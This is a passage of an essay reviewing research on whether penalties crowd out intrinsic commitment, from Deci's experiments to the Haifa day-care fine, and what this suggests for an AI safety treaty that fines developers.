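# Whether Penalties Crowd Out Commitment, and What That Means for an AI Treaty

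## The claim that enforcement can weaken commitment

Some people follow a rule because they fear a fine, some because everyone around them does, and some because they think it is right. Psychologists and economists have found that attaching a payment or a penalty to a behaviour sometimes weakens a person's own reasons for it, an effect economists call crowding out. Sometimes it strengthens those reasons instead, which is called crowding in.

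A treaty that fines AI developers for not testing their models could leave a careful company less careful than it was without the treaty. Suppose a company tests its models carefully before release because its staff think it right to do so, though no law requires it. The fine would give the company a second reason to test, and would probably lead less scrupulous companies to start testing. But if the fine also weakened the staff's own reason, the company might quietly drop the tests that an inspector can't check, or come to regard the fine as one more cost of an early launch.

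The staff began with internalized commitment, meaning they followed a norm because they accepted it, and nobody had to pay, threaten or shame them. The crowding-out claim is that a penalty can weaken this commitment. Judging whether the claim applies to a treaty requires some account of how governments come to follow norms.

### Three ways to move a state

The account international lawyers use most in this debate comes from two American law professors, Ryan Goodman and Derek Jinks. Their paper *How to Influence States* (2004) distinguished coercion, persuasion and acculturation. Their book *Socializing States* (2013) replaced "coercion" with "material inducement", a better label because it covers rewards as well as threats.

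Material inducement, persuasion and acculturation can each lead a government to abolish the death penalty. Material inducement works through costs and benefits such as fines, trade sanctions, aid or market access. The European Union admits no country that keeps the death penalty, so a government that abolishes it in order to join is responding to material inducement. Persuasion changes what an actor believes to be right or true, as when legislators study the evidence on deterrence and wrongful convictions and conclude that the state should not execute people. Under acculturation, a government abolishes the death penalty because its neighbours have all done so and it does not want to differ from them. *International Law and State Socialization* (Goodman and Jinks 2005), a reply to two critics, defines acculturation as adopting the beliefs and habits of the surrounding culture without weighing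 either their merits or the material costs of conforming.

Goodman and Jinks found a documented case in Britain's dealings with the Genocide Convention. In 1948, British officials thought the treaty unnecessary because genocide was already a crime under international law. They gave way as it became clear that hardly anyone agreed with them. Before the final vote, the attorney general, Hartley Shawcross, warned the foreign secretary that a refusal would leave Britain in a minority with the Slav states and South Africa. Britain voted in favour. Nobody had threatened it or changed its mind about genocide, which it already condemned. On Goodman and Jinks's reading, it voted that way because the government disliked being an outlier.

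Acculturation and inducement are harder to separate than their labels suggest. Goodman and Jinks concede that social pressure moves people because they feel it as a loss. With inducement, the actor stands to lose money and market access, and with acculturation, standing and peace of mind. A finance minister who worries about the country's reputation may have both kinds of loss in mind. All three mechanisms produce the same change of law, so identifying which one was at work requires further evidence, such as the internal memoranda in the British case.

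The relation between acculturation and internalized commitment is also uncertain. States often ratify human rights treaties and carry on as before. Harold Koh, one of Goodman and Jinks's critics, saw acculturation as a halfway stage between coercion and persuasion. Goodman and Jinks replied that shallow conformity can deepen. Ratification gives domestic campaigners something to use in pressing their case. Officials who profess a norm in public find it uncomfortable to reject it in private, and other governments learn that signing is easy and begin to ask for more. If this is right, some of the commitment that a penalty might damage will have begun as conformity and may still be becoming firmer.

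Goodman and Jinks also concede in their reply that coercion, persuasion and acculturation act on particular individuals, not on states as such, and that state practice reflects the effects on those individuals. The same holds for companies. A company would pay a treaty fine, but the commitment the fine might weaken belongs to engineers and managers, who would not pay any of it themselves.

### From blood donors to treaties

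The idea that payment can spoil a good motive entered social science through *The Gift Relationship* (1970), by the British social policy scholar Richard Titmuss. He compared Britain, where blood donors were unpaid, with the United States, where many people sold their blood. According to IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities*, Titmuss argued that payment would attract poorer people who needed the money and were more likely to carry diseases such as hepatitis, and that it would drive away people who gave for altruistic reasons. Only the second effect is crowding out. The first could lower the quality of the blood supply even if no donor's motives changed. A comparison of two countries cannot separate these effects, so Titmuss's evidence for crowding out was rather weak.

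Edward Deci's *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971) reported two laboratory experiments and one field experiment, each with three periods. The experimental group received a reward only in the middle period, and the control group never received one. Deci compared how much each group's motivation changed between the first period and the last. In the laboratory, college students worked on a puzzle that most of them enjoyed. Deci left the room for some minutes in each session and recorded how long they kept working on it when they were free to read magazines instead. He used this time as a measure of intrinsic motivation, meaning the wish to do a thing for its own sake. Relative to the control group, motivation tended to fall below its earlier level after a period of pay and to rise after praise. The samples were small, and Deci himself wrote only that motivation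 "tended" to change in these ways.

The third period matters because, while the money is on offer, nobody can tell whether a student works for the money or out of interest in the puzzle. Once the money stops, any motivation that remains is the student's own.

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published a companion result in 1973 with nursery-school children who already liked to draw. Some were promised a certificate for drawing, some got the same certificate as a surprise, and some got nothing. A week or two later, the children who had been promised a certificate spent about half as much free time drawing as the others. The surprise certificate did not reduce drawing, which suggests that the bargain caused the decline rather than the reward itself. This fits Deci's explanation. According to *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), a later account of these experiments, rewards undermine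 intrinsic motivation when people experience them as controlling, as when they feel that money is buying them.

Psychologists have argued ever since about how robust the effect is, and the experiments differ from a treaty in two ways. The experimenters gave rewards, while treaties mostly threaten penalties. This difference probably matters less, because if feeling controlled does the damage, a fine should produce that feeling at least as readily as a reward. The larger difference is the motive. Deci's students liked the puzzle and the children liked drawing, but few people test software for dangerous behaviour because it is fun. When nobody makes them do it, they do it out of a sense of duty, which might withstand outside control better or worse than enjoyment does.

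The Swiss economist Bruno Frey brought the two lines of work together in the 1990s. He argued that economists should consider two effects of any price change. The ordinary effect is that people do more of what pays. The crowding effect is on their other motives, and it can work in the opposite direction. His best-known evidence concerns civic duty. He and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of a Swiss community being considered as a site for a nuclear waste repository. About half said they would accept it. When the interviewers added an offer of yearly compensation, acceptance dropped to about a quarter. The vocabulary has since spread well beyond economics. Lapinski et al., in *Persuasive communication, financial incentives, and social norms*, use "motivation crowding" for any influence of a financial incentive on a person's other motives, which they call crowding out when it undermines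 those motives and crowding in when it enhances them.

Goodman and Jinks applied the idea to treaties in their chapter *Social Mechanisms to Promote International Human Rights* (2013). It appeared in a volume revisiting the "spiral model", a leading theory of how repressive governments come to respect human rights. In the model, a government passes through five stages: repression, denial, tactical concessions, formal acceptance of the norms, and behaviour that matches them. Outsiders encourage this progress through force, material incentives, argument, and help in building the capacity to comply. Its creators took these influences to be broadly complementary, an assumption Goodman and Jinks called empirically suspect. They granted that the model allowed for "backlash", in which a government hardens its resistance to foreign pressure, but backlash is only the most visible way pressure can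 go wrong. They wanted researchers to look also for subtler effects, which officials might not notice in themselves and which need not involve any calculation.

### Two fallacies

The chapter gives names to two mistakes behind the assumption that all pressures work together.

The separability fallacy is the belief that incentives leave other motives untouched. On this view, the threat of a fine gives a company a new reason to comply without affecting its staff's conviction. Much ordinary economic analysis of penalties assumes this, usually without stating it. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2011), in *Economic incentives and social preferences*, surveyed 50 experimental studies and found that separability often fails. Incentives and motives such as altruism or ethical norms were sometimes substitutes, so that more of one meant less of the other, and sometimes complements.

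The additive fallacy is the belief that more kinds of pressure always produce more compliance. This mistake about policy follows naturally from the mistaken assumption that motives are separable. If no instrument could interfere with another, a treaty with fines, inspections, training funds and public reporting would have to do better than one with only training funds and public reporting, and drafters would need to consider only the expense. If motives are not separable, that conclusion doesn't follow, and drafters also have to consider how each new instrument affects the ones already working.

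Adding fines may still be a good idea. Even if a fine weakens commitment a little, it may raise compliance a good deal, because fear of the fine adds more compliance than the lost commitment takes away. Total compliance falls only when crowding out is severe. Pointing out the fallacies removes a reason for confidence in heavy enforcement, but it does not give a reason against it.

The fallacies also don't explain how a penalty could weaken commitment, but researchers have proposed several mechanisms. People can come to treat a fine as the price of breaking a rule. A penalty can signal that violations are common, which discourages people who do their share only while they believe that others do theirs. It can cause overjustification, where an act has both a moral and a material reason and nobody, including the actor, can tell which one drives it. It can also provoke control aversion, where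 people are less willing to do something because they are made to do it.

### Managing compliance or enforcing it

Treaty scholars already disagreed about penalties when they encountered the idea of crowding out. One camp, the managerial school, holds that states mostly intend to keep their treaties and that dialogue and practical help will resolve most lapses. The other holds that treaties can do without penalties only if they require little of states.

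In *On Compliance*, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes (1993) make the managerial case, which starts from the claim that states generally tend to comply with treaties. Governments don't have time to keep reassessing the merits of every treaty, so officials follow the rules, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has a heavy burden of persuasion. States also help write the treaties they join, and often revise their view of their own interests during the negotiations. Officials also feel some obligation to keep a promise. Chayes and Chayes argue that breaches usually come from vague wording, a lack of money or administrative skill, or the time it takes to change an economy. They consider sanctions the wrong remedy for these problems, as well as "costly, difficult to mobilize, and of doubtful efficacy". They recommend better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial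 assistance, and transparency about what each party is doing.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied with an analogy to school orchestras in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to rehearsal time have hurt the music. She counts mistakes at concerts in her own district and in one that made no cuts, finds equally few in both, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has overlooked that orchestras choose easier pieces when they rehearse less. Governments likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. A good compliance record may therefore show only that treaties mostly require what states would have done anyway.

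Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as the difference between what it requires and what states would have done without it. They model two trading countries that would each set a tariff of 100 percent without a treaty. Deeper mutual cuts benefit both, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit, and a country will comply only if it would lose at least as much from the other's retaliation as it would gain by cheating. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if a violator faces two periods of retaliation. A cut of about 37 percent holds only if retaliation lasts forever, and no threat of retaliation in the model can sustain a deeper one. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the finding that deeper treaties need heavier punishment does not depend on them much.

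The two sides disagree about the starting point as well as the remedy. Downs and colleagues describe good compliance as the managerial school's central empirical finding. Chayes and Chayes had been more careful, writing that nobody can verify the general level of compliance and that the propensity to comply is an assumption to adopt because it is useful.

Crowding out gives the managerial side a new argument against sanctions. The Chayeses object that sanctions are hard to use, and a treaty drafter can answer them by designing better sanctions, such as automatic ones written into the treaty and applied by all parties together. Better sanctions would not prevent crowding out and might make it worse, since a more credible penalty is also more conspicuous. Crowding out would also undermine the tariff model's calculations, which assume that punishment changes the consequences of cheating but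 not the wish to cheat. If a penalty makes officials care less about the norm, the wish to cheat grows along with the punishment, and the treaty needs a heavier penalty than the model indicates.

Penalties would then do harm even where they deter. Even if a fine stopped every violation an inspector can see, conduct that no inspector sees would still depend on people's own motives, which the fine would have weakened. And if governments later lifted the fine, because of a change of administration or a quarrel among the parties, they might find less voluntary compliance than before they imposed it, much as Deci did when the pay stopped.

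But the orchestra story also counts against this argument, because penalties can crowd out only a commitment that exists. If states and companies have kept their promises mainly because the promises were easy, we can learn little from their good record about how committed they would be to a hard one, and fines for breaking a treaty's hard obligations might crowd out very little.

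## The fine that became a price

The best-known case of a penalty apparently making behaviour worse comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports an experiment that ran from January to June 1998 at ten private centres in the same part of the city. Each centre had 28 to 37 children aged one to four and closed at 4 p.m. The contract with parents set the hours but did not mention lateness. When a parent came late, a teacher stayed with the child. Teachers took turns doing this and had known about the duty when they accepted the job. Few parents came after 4:30.

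For four weeks the researchers only recorded late arrivals. From the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres charged parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving more than ten minutes late. The other four charged no fine. The managers announced the fine on the bulletin board, giving no reason except that some parents had been coming late. They added the fines to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels, and the money went to the owner, so the teacher who stayed late got nothing extra. At the start of week 17 they cancelled the fine without explanation, and the researchers recorded late arrivals for four more weeks.

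These are the average numbers of late arrivals per centre per week, computed from the published figures for each centre:

| | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine) | Weeks 17–20 (fine cancelled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fined centres | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four control centres | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

A centre had roughly 170 pick-ups a week, so about one in 20 was late before the fine and one in ten under it. Lateness rose gradually in all six fined centres. Late pick-ups dipped to 6.5 per centre in the first week of the fine, then climbed to 11, 14, 17 and 20 over the next four weeks. From the ninth week until the fine ended, they averaged about 18.5, almost the same as after cancellation. The apparent further rise, from an average of 16.4 during the fine to 18.7 after it, therefore mostly reflects the slow start.

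The fine was small, though parents would have noticed it. Illegal parking carried a fine of 75 shekels, and a babysitter charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour. A parent who came half an hour late paid about what a sitter would have charged, and one who came an hour late paid less. Gneezy and Rustichini expected a very large fine to stop parents coming late, and they observed that American centres which charge heavily by the length of the delay seem to have few late parents.

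### Information or purchase

Gneezy and Rustichini proposed two explanations for why lateness rose and stayed high after the fine ended, and concluded that their data could refute neither.

According to the information explanation, parents had been holding back because they did not know whether a centre would ignore frequent lateness or expel the child. When the managers introduced a fine, parents concluded that it was the worst they had to fear. They tested this by coming late a little more often each week, and when nothing else happened, they carried on. Cancelling the fine did not change what they had learned about the managers.

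Gneezy and Rustichini model this as a game. The owner is equally likely to be severe or mild, and parents can't tell which. A severe owner can expel a child, while a mild one can only charge a fine, *f*. Being late is worth *v* to a parent, which is more than *f*. Taking any action has some downside for the owner. Until the owner acts, parents limit their lateness to *d\**, the most that both types will let pass. An owner who charges a fine reveals that she is mild, since a severe owner would have expelled someone. Parents then come as late as they like, because each delay is worth *v* to them and costs at most *f*, and they continue to do so if *f* drops to zero.

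The parents in this game are selfish throughout. They feel no guilt about the teacher even before the fine, so the fine cannot remove any. If the game describes what happened in Haifa, the result has nothing to do with crowding out. One difficulty is that an owner who behaved as the model predicts would never have introduced the fine. In Haifa the idea came from the researchers, so parents who drew conclusions about the managers from the fine were judging them by somebody else's decision.

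On the purchase explanation, parents had thought of the teacher who stayed behind as a generous person whose patience they should not abuse. The fine turned her generosity into a service with a price. People feel free to buy as much of a service as they like, so the parents stopped feeling guilty. This would be crowding out, but the explanation needs extra assumptions. Parents must treat a charge as a price even when the managers call it a fine, and they must keep thinking of the service as a commodity after it becomes free again. Gneezy and Rustichini summed up the last assumption as "once a commodity, always a commodity", and admitted that they were using three social norms to explain three facts.

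They also mentioned a simpler possibility. A teacher who has to stay for one child loses little more time if she stays for three, so a parent's lateness does less harm when others are late too. A centre could settle into a state where few parents come late or one where many do, and the fine may have moved it from the first to the second.

The right policy depends on which explanation is correct. If parents were responding to information, a centre could have avoided the problem by reminding them that they could still be expelled as well as fined. If they were buying a service, a heavier penalty might still have made them arrive on time, but it would not have restored their concern for the teacher.

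Several kinds of evidence would help to separate the two explanations. If a centre told parents from the start what the worst consequence of lateness was, they would learn nothing new from a later fine, so a rise in lateness would count against the information explanation. A one-off laboratory experiment provides a similar test, because the participants have no continuing relationship in which worse consequences might follow. Where the money goes also matters, because parents who think they are buying something must think they are paying the person who supplies it or bears the cost, whereas they can learn the limit of their punishment from a fine whoever receives the money. Researchers can also ask people whether they felt guilty or feared something worse.

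Gneezy and Rustichini had one piece of evidence of their own, from an experiment in which people answered 50 questions from an IQ test for a flat payment of 60 shekels. Three groups were also promised 0.10, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer, and a fourth heard nothing about extra pay. The group promised 0.10 shekels did worse than every other group, including the one with no bonus. Fear of an unknown punishment can't easily explain that result, which fits the idea that naming a price changes how people see a task. But the tiny bonus may instead have led participants to think the experimenters didn't much care about the answers.

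### Prices and sanctions

*Prices and Sanctions* (1984), by the legal economist Robert Cooter, defines a price as money paid for doing something permitted, and a sanction as a detriment imposed for doing something forbidden. A parking meter charges a price and a parking ticket is a sanction, even if the sums are the same. Cooter was mainly interested in the incentives. A price usually rises with the amount of the activity, so people adjust how much they do when the price changes. A sanction imposes a sudden penalty once conduct becomes unlawful, so most people stay within the law and hardly react to modest changes in the penalty's size. He concluded that officials should set prices when they can measure the harm an activity does, and sanctions when they know what conduct they want but can't measure the harm.

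The managers in Haifa announced a fine, but it had the features of a price. It was small, it appeared on the same bill as the ordinary fee, and parents who paid it repeatedly faced no further penalty. Parents seem to have judged it by these features and ignored the label, and governments may do the same with treaty penalties.

Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, directly studied how people classify such decisions. Participants played managers in an industry that had agreed to cut its pollution. They faced a social dilemma, in which each person does better by not cooperating but everyone does better if all cooperate. In the first two of three studies, a weak sanction for breaking the agreement led to less cooperation than no sanction. The second study suggested a reason, which is that participants who faced a sanction were more likely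 to see their choice as a business decision than an ethical one. The third study supported a two-step account in which the presence of a sanction affects which kind of decision people think they are making and, once they see it as business, the strength of the sanction determines whether cooperating is in their interest. Cooperation should therefore fall when a weak sanction is introduced and recover as the sanction gets stronger.

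Messick later built a general theory on this idea with Weber and Kopelman in *A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas*. They propose that people ask themselves, often without noticing, what someone like them does in a situation like this one. If so, an incentive can change behaviour by changing how people see the situation, before they weigh any costs. The pollution experiments fit this theory better than they fit the information explanation, because participants without a sanction had no obvious reason to imagine a secret and more severe one. The experiments are also closer to corporate life than the day-care study is, although the participants ran imaginary factories and lost no real profit by running them cleanly.

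The Swiss survey by Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee points to a similar change of classification when people are offered money rather than fined. Interviewers spoke to 305 residents in 1993, shortly before a vote on the nuclear waste repository. Offering compensation halved acceptance of the repository, from 50.8 to 24.6 percent. The offers ranged from roughly $2,200 to $6,500 a year per person, and their size made no clear difference. When the interviewers raised the amount for everyone who had refused, only one person changed their mind. *From the Price to the Crowding Effect* (Frey 1997) uses the survey as one of its two main illustrations of crowding theory.

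The information explanation could also apply to the survey, since a generous offer might suggest that the site is dangerous. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked about this, and few respondents saw a connection between the amount of money and the risk. That makes a loss of civic duty the more likely cause. But the offer was hypothetical, so respondents gave up nothing by refusing it.

*Fines vs. Fees* (Teixeira, 2024) reports an online experiment in which participants could take money from another player. Some had to pay a fixed fee before taking anything, and others paid a fine of the same amount afterwards. The fee reduced the total that people took, while the fine had no significant effect. This is the opposite of what we would expect if penalties did harm because people mistake them for prices, since the fee looks more like a price. With either penalty, people took money less often but took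 more when they did. They also thought that fewer others would take money, but judged it more acceptable to take a lot.

Taking more under a penalty need not mean caring less about the other player. Suppose someone with 200 points faces a player with 800 and wants to end up equal. Without a penalty they take 300, leaving both with 500. With a penalty of 100 points they take 350, leaving both with 450. They take the extra 50 to split the loss from the penalty equally. Teixeira allowed for this by comparing rounds in which the starting amounts differed by the size of the penalty, and people still took more when there was a penalty. Crowding out was about equally strong for the fee and the fine, and the fee did better because it persuaded more people to take nothing. A penalty's resemblance to a price therefore can't fully explain crowding out.

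### Doubts and a second study

The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein doubted that the day-care experiment had happened as described. His objections, which Econlib quoted in October 2005, were part of a wider complaint that behavioural economists accept striking results too easily, published as *Discussion of "Behavioral Economics"* (2006). Rubinstein knew Israel well and called it a country where "rules are rarely enforced", so he wanted to know how the researchers had collected their data. He learned that nobody had checked the research assistants' records, and he could not get permission to speak to the teachers. He also quoted a leading behavioural economist's summary of the study, which said that parents paid for every minute of delay, although the fine was a flat charge.

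Careless records alone would not produce the Haifa pattern, since random errors should affect fined and unfined centres alike. But the fine itself could plausibly have biased the records, because staff who were billing parents had a reason to write down late arrivals they used to overlook. Gneezy and Rustichini wrote that the centres already noted the names of late parents, which makes this less likely. Better recording also would not easily explain why lateness dipped in the first week and then climbed for a month. Still, the study left out two of its original 12 centres because their records were incomplete, so Rubinstein was right to ask how good the other centres' records were.

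Gneezy and Rustichini responded by running the experiment again. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005), a short paper never published in a journal, describes ten centres over 18 weeks, six of which charged the same 10-shekel fine from about the fifth week to the fifteenth. This time the managers agreed that Rubinstein could call them. Gneezy and Rustichini also explained that the fine came from the centres' association, which recommended either no fine or one of 10 shekels. One of them interviewed some of the parents, who confirmed that they had paid. Lateness rose again in the fined centres and stayed flat in the others. It rose a little further after the fine ended, and this time the difference was statistically significant, though the study covered only three weeks after the fine.

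The second study also recorded each family's lateness. Families who were often late at the beginning tended to be late throughout, whether or not their centre had a fine. In centres with a fine, lateness increased more among the families who had already been late most often. Chance alone would have made the increase smaller among these families, since some families who are often late in any four weeks are just having a bad month.

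This finding fits the information explanation rather well. The parents with most to gain from coming late were the ones testing the limits, and they responded most when they learned what the limits were. The finding also fits the purchase explanation, though less neatly. A parent who works next door and is always free at half past three has no use for extra care at any price, so even losing all guilt about lateness would not change when that parent arrives. The finding is evidence against the idea that the fine corrupted the most conscientious parents, because most of the extra lateness came from people whose commitment to punctuality was weak to begin with, or whose jobs made it hard to keep.

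The persistence of the effect can also be interpreted in more than one way. *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024) describes eight laboratory experiments in which one participant, acting as an employer, offers a wage and another chooses how hard to work. Contracts with explicit incentives reduced voluntary effort even after the experimenters had abolished the incentives. But the workers' response to a given wage had hardly changed, and effort fell mainly because employers offered lower wages. So an effect can outlast an incentive without a lasting change in people's motives, if the incentive has changed how others treat them.

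### A fine that parents helped to design

In January 2013 the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, began fining parents for late pick-ups at its 32 after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, compared the results with those in Haifa. They estimated that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013, a drop of nearly 40 percent.

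Only about 0.6 percent of pick-ups there were late in 2012, so punctuality was already the norm. The town had been sending a reminder letter to parents who came late. Lateness cost the town about 9,000 euros a year out of a budget of 127 million, so money was not the main concern. The mayor talked about staff who had their own families to get home to, and about a parent who stopped at the supermarket and arrived an hour late.

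The penalty differed from Haifa's in almost every respect. A working group of parents, staff, councillors and officials spent a year designing it, and the council passed it by 34 votes to 3. A first delay of up to 15 minutes was free. After that, parents paid between 1 and 10 euros, depending on household income, for each quarter of an hour they began. A two-child family living on two minimum wages owed 12 euros for an hour's delay, more than either parent earned in that hour, and the richest families owed 40. The working group had discussed making lateness more expensive than a nanny, whereas in Haifa an hour's lateness cost less than a babysitter. The town also warned that it could exclude the children of parents who were repeatedly late, but it did not specify how many late pickups would lead to exclusion.

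Both explanations of the Haifa result predict that a penalty like this would work. The threat of exclusion kept parents uncertain about how bad the consequences could get, and the town's letter reminded families of their obligation to the staff. Involving parents may also have made the fine seem legitimate. Frey argued from Swiss evidence that taking part in decisions through referendums tends to strengthen civic virtue. But the fine may equally have worked because it was expensive, and Deschamps and Pénin acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the money from that of the consultation. The town never excluded a child, so any effect of exclusion came from the threat alone.

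The estimate of the fall is also rough, because there was no control group and the 2012 figure is scaled up from the 11 centres, out of 32, that had kept usable records. These centres were probably fairly typical. In the first five months of 2013 they had about 31 late pick-ups a month, which scales up to 91, close to the town's actual monthly average for the year. In the same 11 centres, late pick-ups between January and May fell from 271 in 2012 to 157 in 2013. The true fall may have been larger, because staff had less reason to record lateness before they could charge for it. The three centres where lateness rose were among those that had reported the least of it the year before, so their staff may have started keeping better records. The average delay shortened only slightly, from 14 to 13 minutes, and by May it had risen above the 2012 average.

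### Surveys and contracts

In *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (2020), Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues tried to test the effect under tighter control, using an online survey based on the day-care study. They asked respondents what they would do as parents and, in a separate study, what they would do when reporting income for tax. Some respondents read about one of two fines, and others about a measure that appealed to social norms. Fines reduced how much rule-breaking people expected of themselves and others, but their answers returned to their starting level when the fine was removed. The researchers also asked about reasons, and found little sign that fines displaced social motives or changed people's worries about unspecified consequences in the way the information explanation requires.

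These results count against both explanations, but only as far as people can predict their own behaviour. Most people believe that fines deter, and a survey may mainly record that belief. The Haifa result was interesting because parents did something few would have predicted. The same doubt applies to the Swiss survey, although residents there were at least about to vote on a real repository.

In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab* (Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup, 2020), participants accepted a contract to do a real task and received their pay up front. If they then failed to do the task, they kept the money, but their partner had to do extra work. Some participants owed nothing for failing, some owed their partner a small payment out of proportion to the extra work, and some owed a payment in proportion to it. On average, performance was the same in all three conditions.

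The average combined two opposite effects that cancelled out. The researchers had measured how much weight each person gave to other people's interests. The payments considerably reduced performance among those who gave them a lot of weight, but increased it among the more selfish, as ordinary economics would predict. In a fourth condition the payment went to the experimenter, so nobody could see it as compensating the partner, and the considerate participants performed more often.

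The contracts were one-off deals with specified consequences, which left little room for fear of something worse. Kornhauser and colleagues therefore took the results as causal evidence that people treat a fine as a price. Hoeppner, Freund and Depoorter (2017), in *The Moral-Hazard Effect of Liquidated Damages*, reported a compatible result from another contract experiment, in which stating the damages for a breach in advance made people less likely to keep the contract. They attributed this partly to resentment, since a partner who names the damages at the outset seems to expect a breach.

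The experiment by Kornhauser and colleagues may have a less dramatic explanation. A considerate person performs the task to spare the partner extra work. If the partner is paid for that work, failing to perform does less harm, so an equally considerate person has less reason to perform. This explanation fits best when the payment is in proportion to the work, and hardly at all when it is a token sum. It also fits Haifa badly. Parents there may have thought they were buying the teacher's time, but the fine went to the owner, and the teacher still went home late without being paid for it. A parent who cared about her had as much reason to be on time as before.

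## What a penalty tells people about others and about themselves

Both explanations of the Haifa result concern the dealings between a parent and a centre. A penalty can also change what people believe about their neighbours and colleagues, how much credit they get for behaving well, and what they think their own motives are. Some people also resent being made to do something, even if they were already doing it.

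### News about other people

Conditional cooperators do their share as long as they believe that others do theirs. A new penalty can weaken that belief, because managers seldom penalize things that hardly anyone does. If a company announces that it will dock the pay of anyone who files a false expense claim, an honest employee may conclude that false claims are common and that she has been losing money by not making them. She may then pad a few claims that the auditors are unlikely to check.

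Sliwka (2007), in *Trust as a Signal of a Social Norm and the Hidden Costs*, built a model of this reasoning. An employer decides whether to trust her staff or control them, for instance by paying them by results. Some staff are selfish, and others are fair, meaning they care about the employer's interests as well as their own. The rest are conformists, who act fairly if they believe that most people with settled views are fair, and selfishly if they don't. The employer has seen how earlier staff behaved, so she knows better than the conformists do whether fair or selfish people are more common. If she trusts her staff, the conformists infer that she has probably found most people fair, and if she controls them, that she has probably found most people selfish.

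Suppose a firm has 100 employees, 20 of them conformists who behave as they think most others do. A fair employee is worth 10 to the firm with or without control, and a selfish one is worth 4 under control and nothing without it. If the employer has learned that 80 percent of the other employees are fair, it gets 840 by trusting them, which is 10 each from the 64 fair employees and the 20 conformists. It gets only 784 by controlling them, because the 16 selfish employees now produce 4 each, but the conformists take control as a sign that selfishness is normal and also fall to 4. If the employer has learned that only 30 percent are fair, it gets 440 with trust and 544 with control. The optimistic employer therefore trusts and the pessimistic one controls, so the conformists can correctly infer from the employer's choice how most others behave. Yet if the conformists had known this from the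 beginning, control would have been the better choice for both employers.

The signal works only if there are neither too few conformists nor too many. With 5 in the example, even the optimistic employer would choose control, because so few people would respond to her trust. With 40, the pessimistic employer would trust her staff in order to pass for an optimist, so the conformists could learn nothing from her choice. Sliwka also expects the effect to matter less where colleagues can watch each other work, since they then have better evidence than the boss's opinion. This may be one reason crowding out appears so often in laboratories, where participants are strangers in an unfamiliar situation.

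In the same model, control can even improve a norm if it drives selfish people away and conformists look only at their own colleagues. Suppose 30 of the employees with settled views are fair and 70 are selfish. If control drives out 50 of the selfish ones and none of the fair ones, the fair employees become the majority and the conformists join them. But this requires that fair people don't mind control, which is doubtful.

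*Can Contracts Signal Social Norms?* (2013) tests the idea in an experiment. Before choosing a contract, some employers learned how other workers had behaved in the past, and others did not. Workers on a fixed wage put in nearly 50 percent more effort when an informed employer had chosen it than when an uninformed employer had. The contract was the same, so the difference must come from what workers thought the employer knew. This is good evidence that people infer a norm from an employer's trust, but less direct evidence that they infer one from a punishment.

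*Undermining trust and cooperation* (Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues, 2006) reports three social dilemma experiments in which some participants played under a sanction for not cooperating, which was then removed. These participants trusted their fellow group members less than participants who had never had a sanction, and in particular were less inclined to believe that the others cooperated from inner motivation. Where trust had been high to begin with, the sanction also reduced cooperation.

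Participants in such an experiment have two reasons to lose trust. They can infer from the sanction that people cheat, and the sanction makes good behaviour hard to interpret. When the whole group cooperates under threat of a fine, participants can't tell who is cooperating willingly, so even a long record of perfect compliance gives them no reason to expect cooperation to continue without the fine. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2005), in *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system*, found that a sanction already in place made participants more pessimistic about how well the group could do, and that participants supported keeping it whatever feedback they received. They concluded that a sanction can create the need for itself, and that introducing one may be hard to reverse.

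### Reassurance and condemnation

People can also draw an encouraging conclusion from a penalty. A conditional cooperator is willing to contribute but fears being taken advantage of. If cheats will be caught, she has less to fear and can go on contributing. A penalty may also show that the community takes a norm seriously, which legal theorists call the expressive function of law. A driver who has always thought of drink-driving as a minor vice may think again when the government makes it a crime, even if the police never stop anyone.

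The conclusion people draw from a penalty should depend on what they believed before. It should reassure people who already thought cheating was rampant, because they expect it to deter others, but people who thought everyone complied may learn only that others cheat. This would explain why the sanction in the experiments by Mulder and colleagues did harm where trust was high.

A review by Balliet and Van Lange of 83 studies, with 7,361 participants in 18 societies, complicates this account. In these studies people played a public goods game, where each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. The possibility of punishment raised cooperation more in societies with high trust than in those with low trust. Balliet and Van Lange's explanation is that people in high-trust societies can count on each other both to contribute and to punish those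 who don't.

The two findings probably differ because they involve different kinds of punishment. In the standard version of the public goods game, members spend some of their own money to punish each other. When a player pays to punish a free-rider, everyone in the group can see that at least one other person cares about the norm. A fine that comes with the rules of the game doesn't show them this. The comparisons also differ, since the review measures how much punishment helps while it is available, and Mulder and colleagues looked at what remained after it was removed. A penalty could easily raise cooperation while it lasts and leave people more suspicious of each other afterwards.

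Who imposes the penalty seems to matter too. In *Fighting Noncooperative Behavior in Organizations* (2006), Mulder, van Dijk and De Cremer report that the harm from a sanction depends on how much people trust other members to cooperate, how much they trust the authority imposing it, and how they view authorities in general.

### Credit for good behaviour

People who make sacrifices to behave well earn the good opinion of others, and most of them want it. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) reports that fewer than 1 percent of donations are anonymous. It also cites a Swiss reform that allowed citizens to vote by post. Voting became easier, but neighbours could no longer see who had gone to the polls. Turnout did not rise overall, and it fell in small communes.

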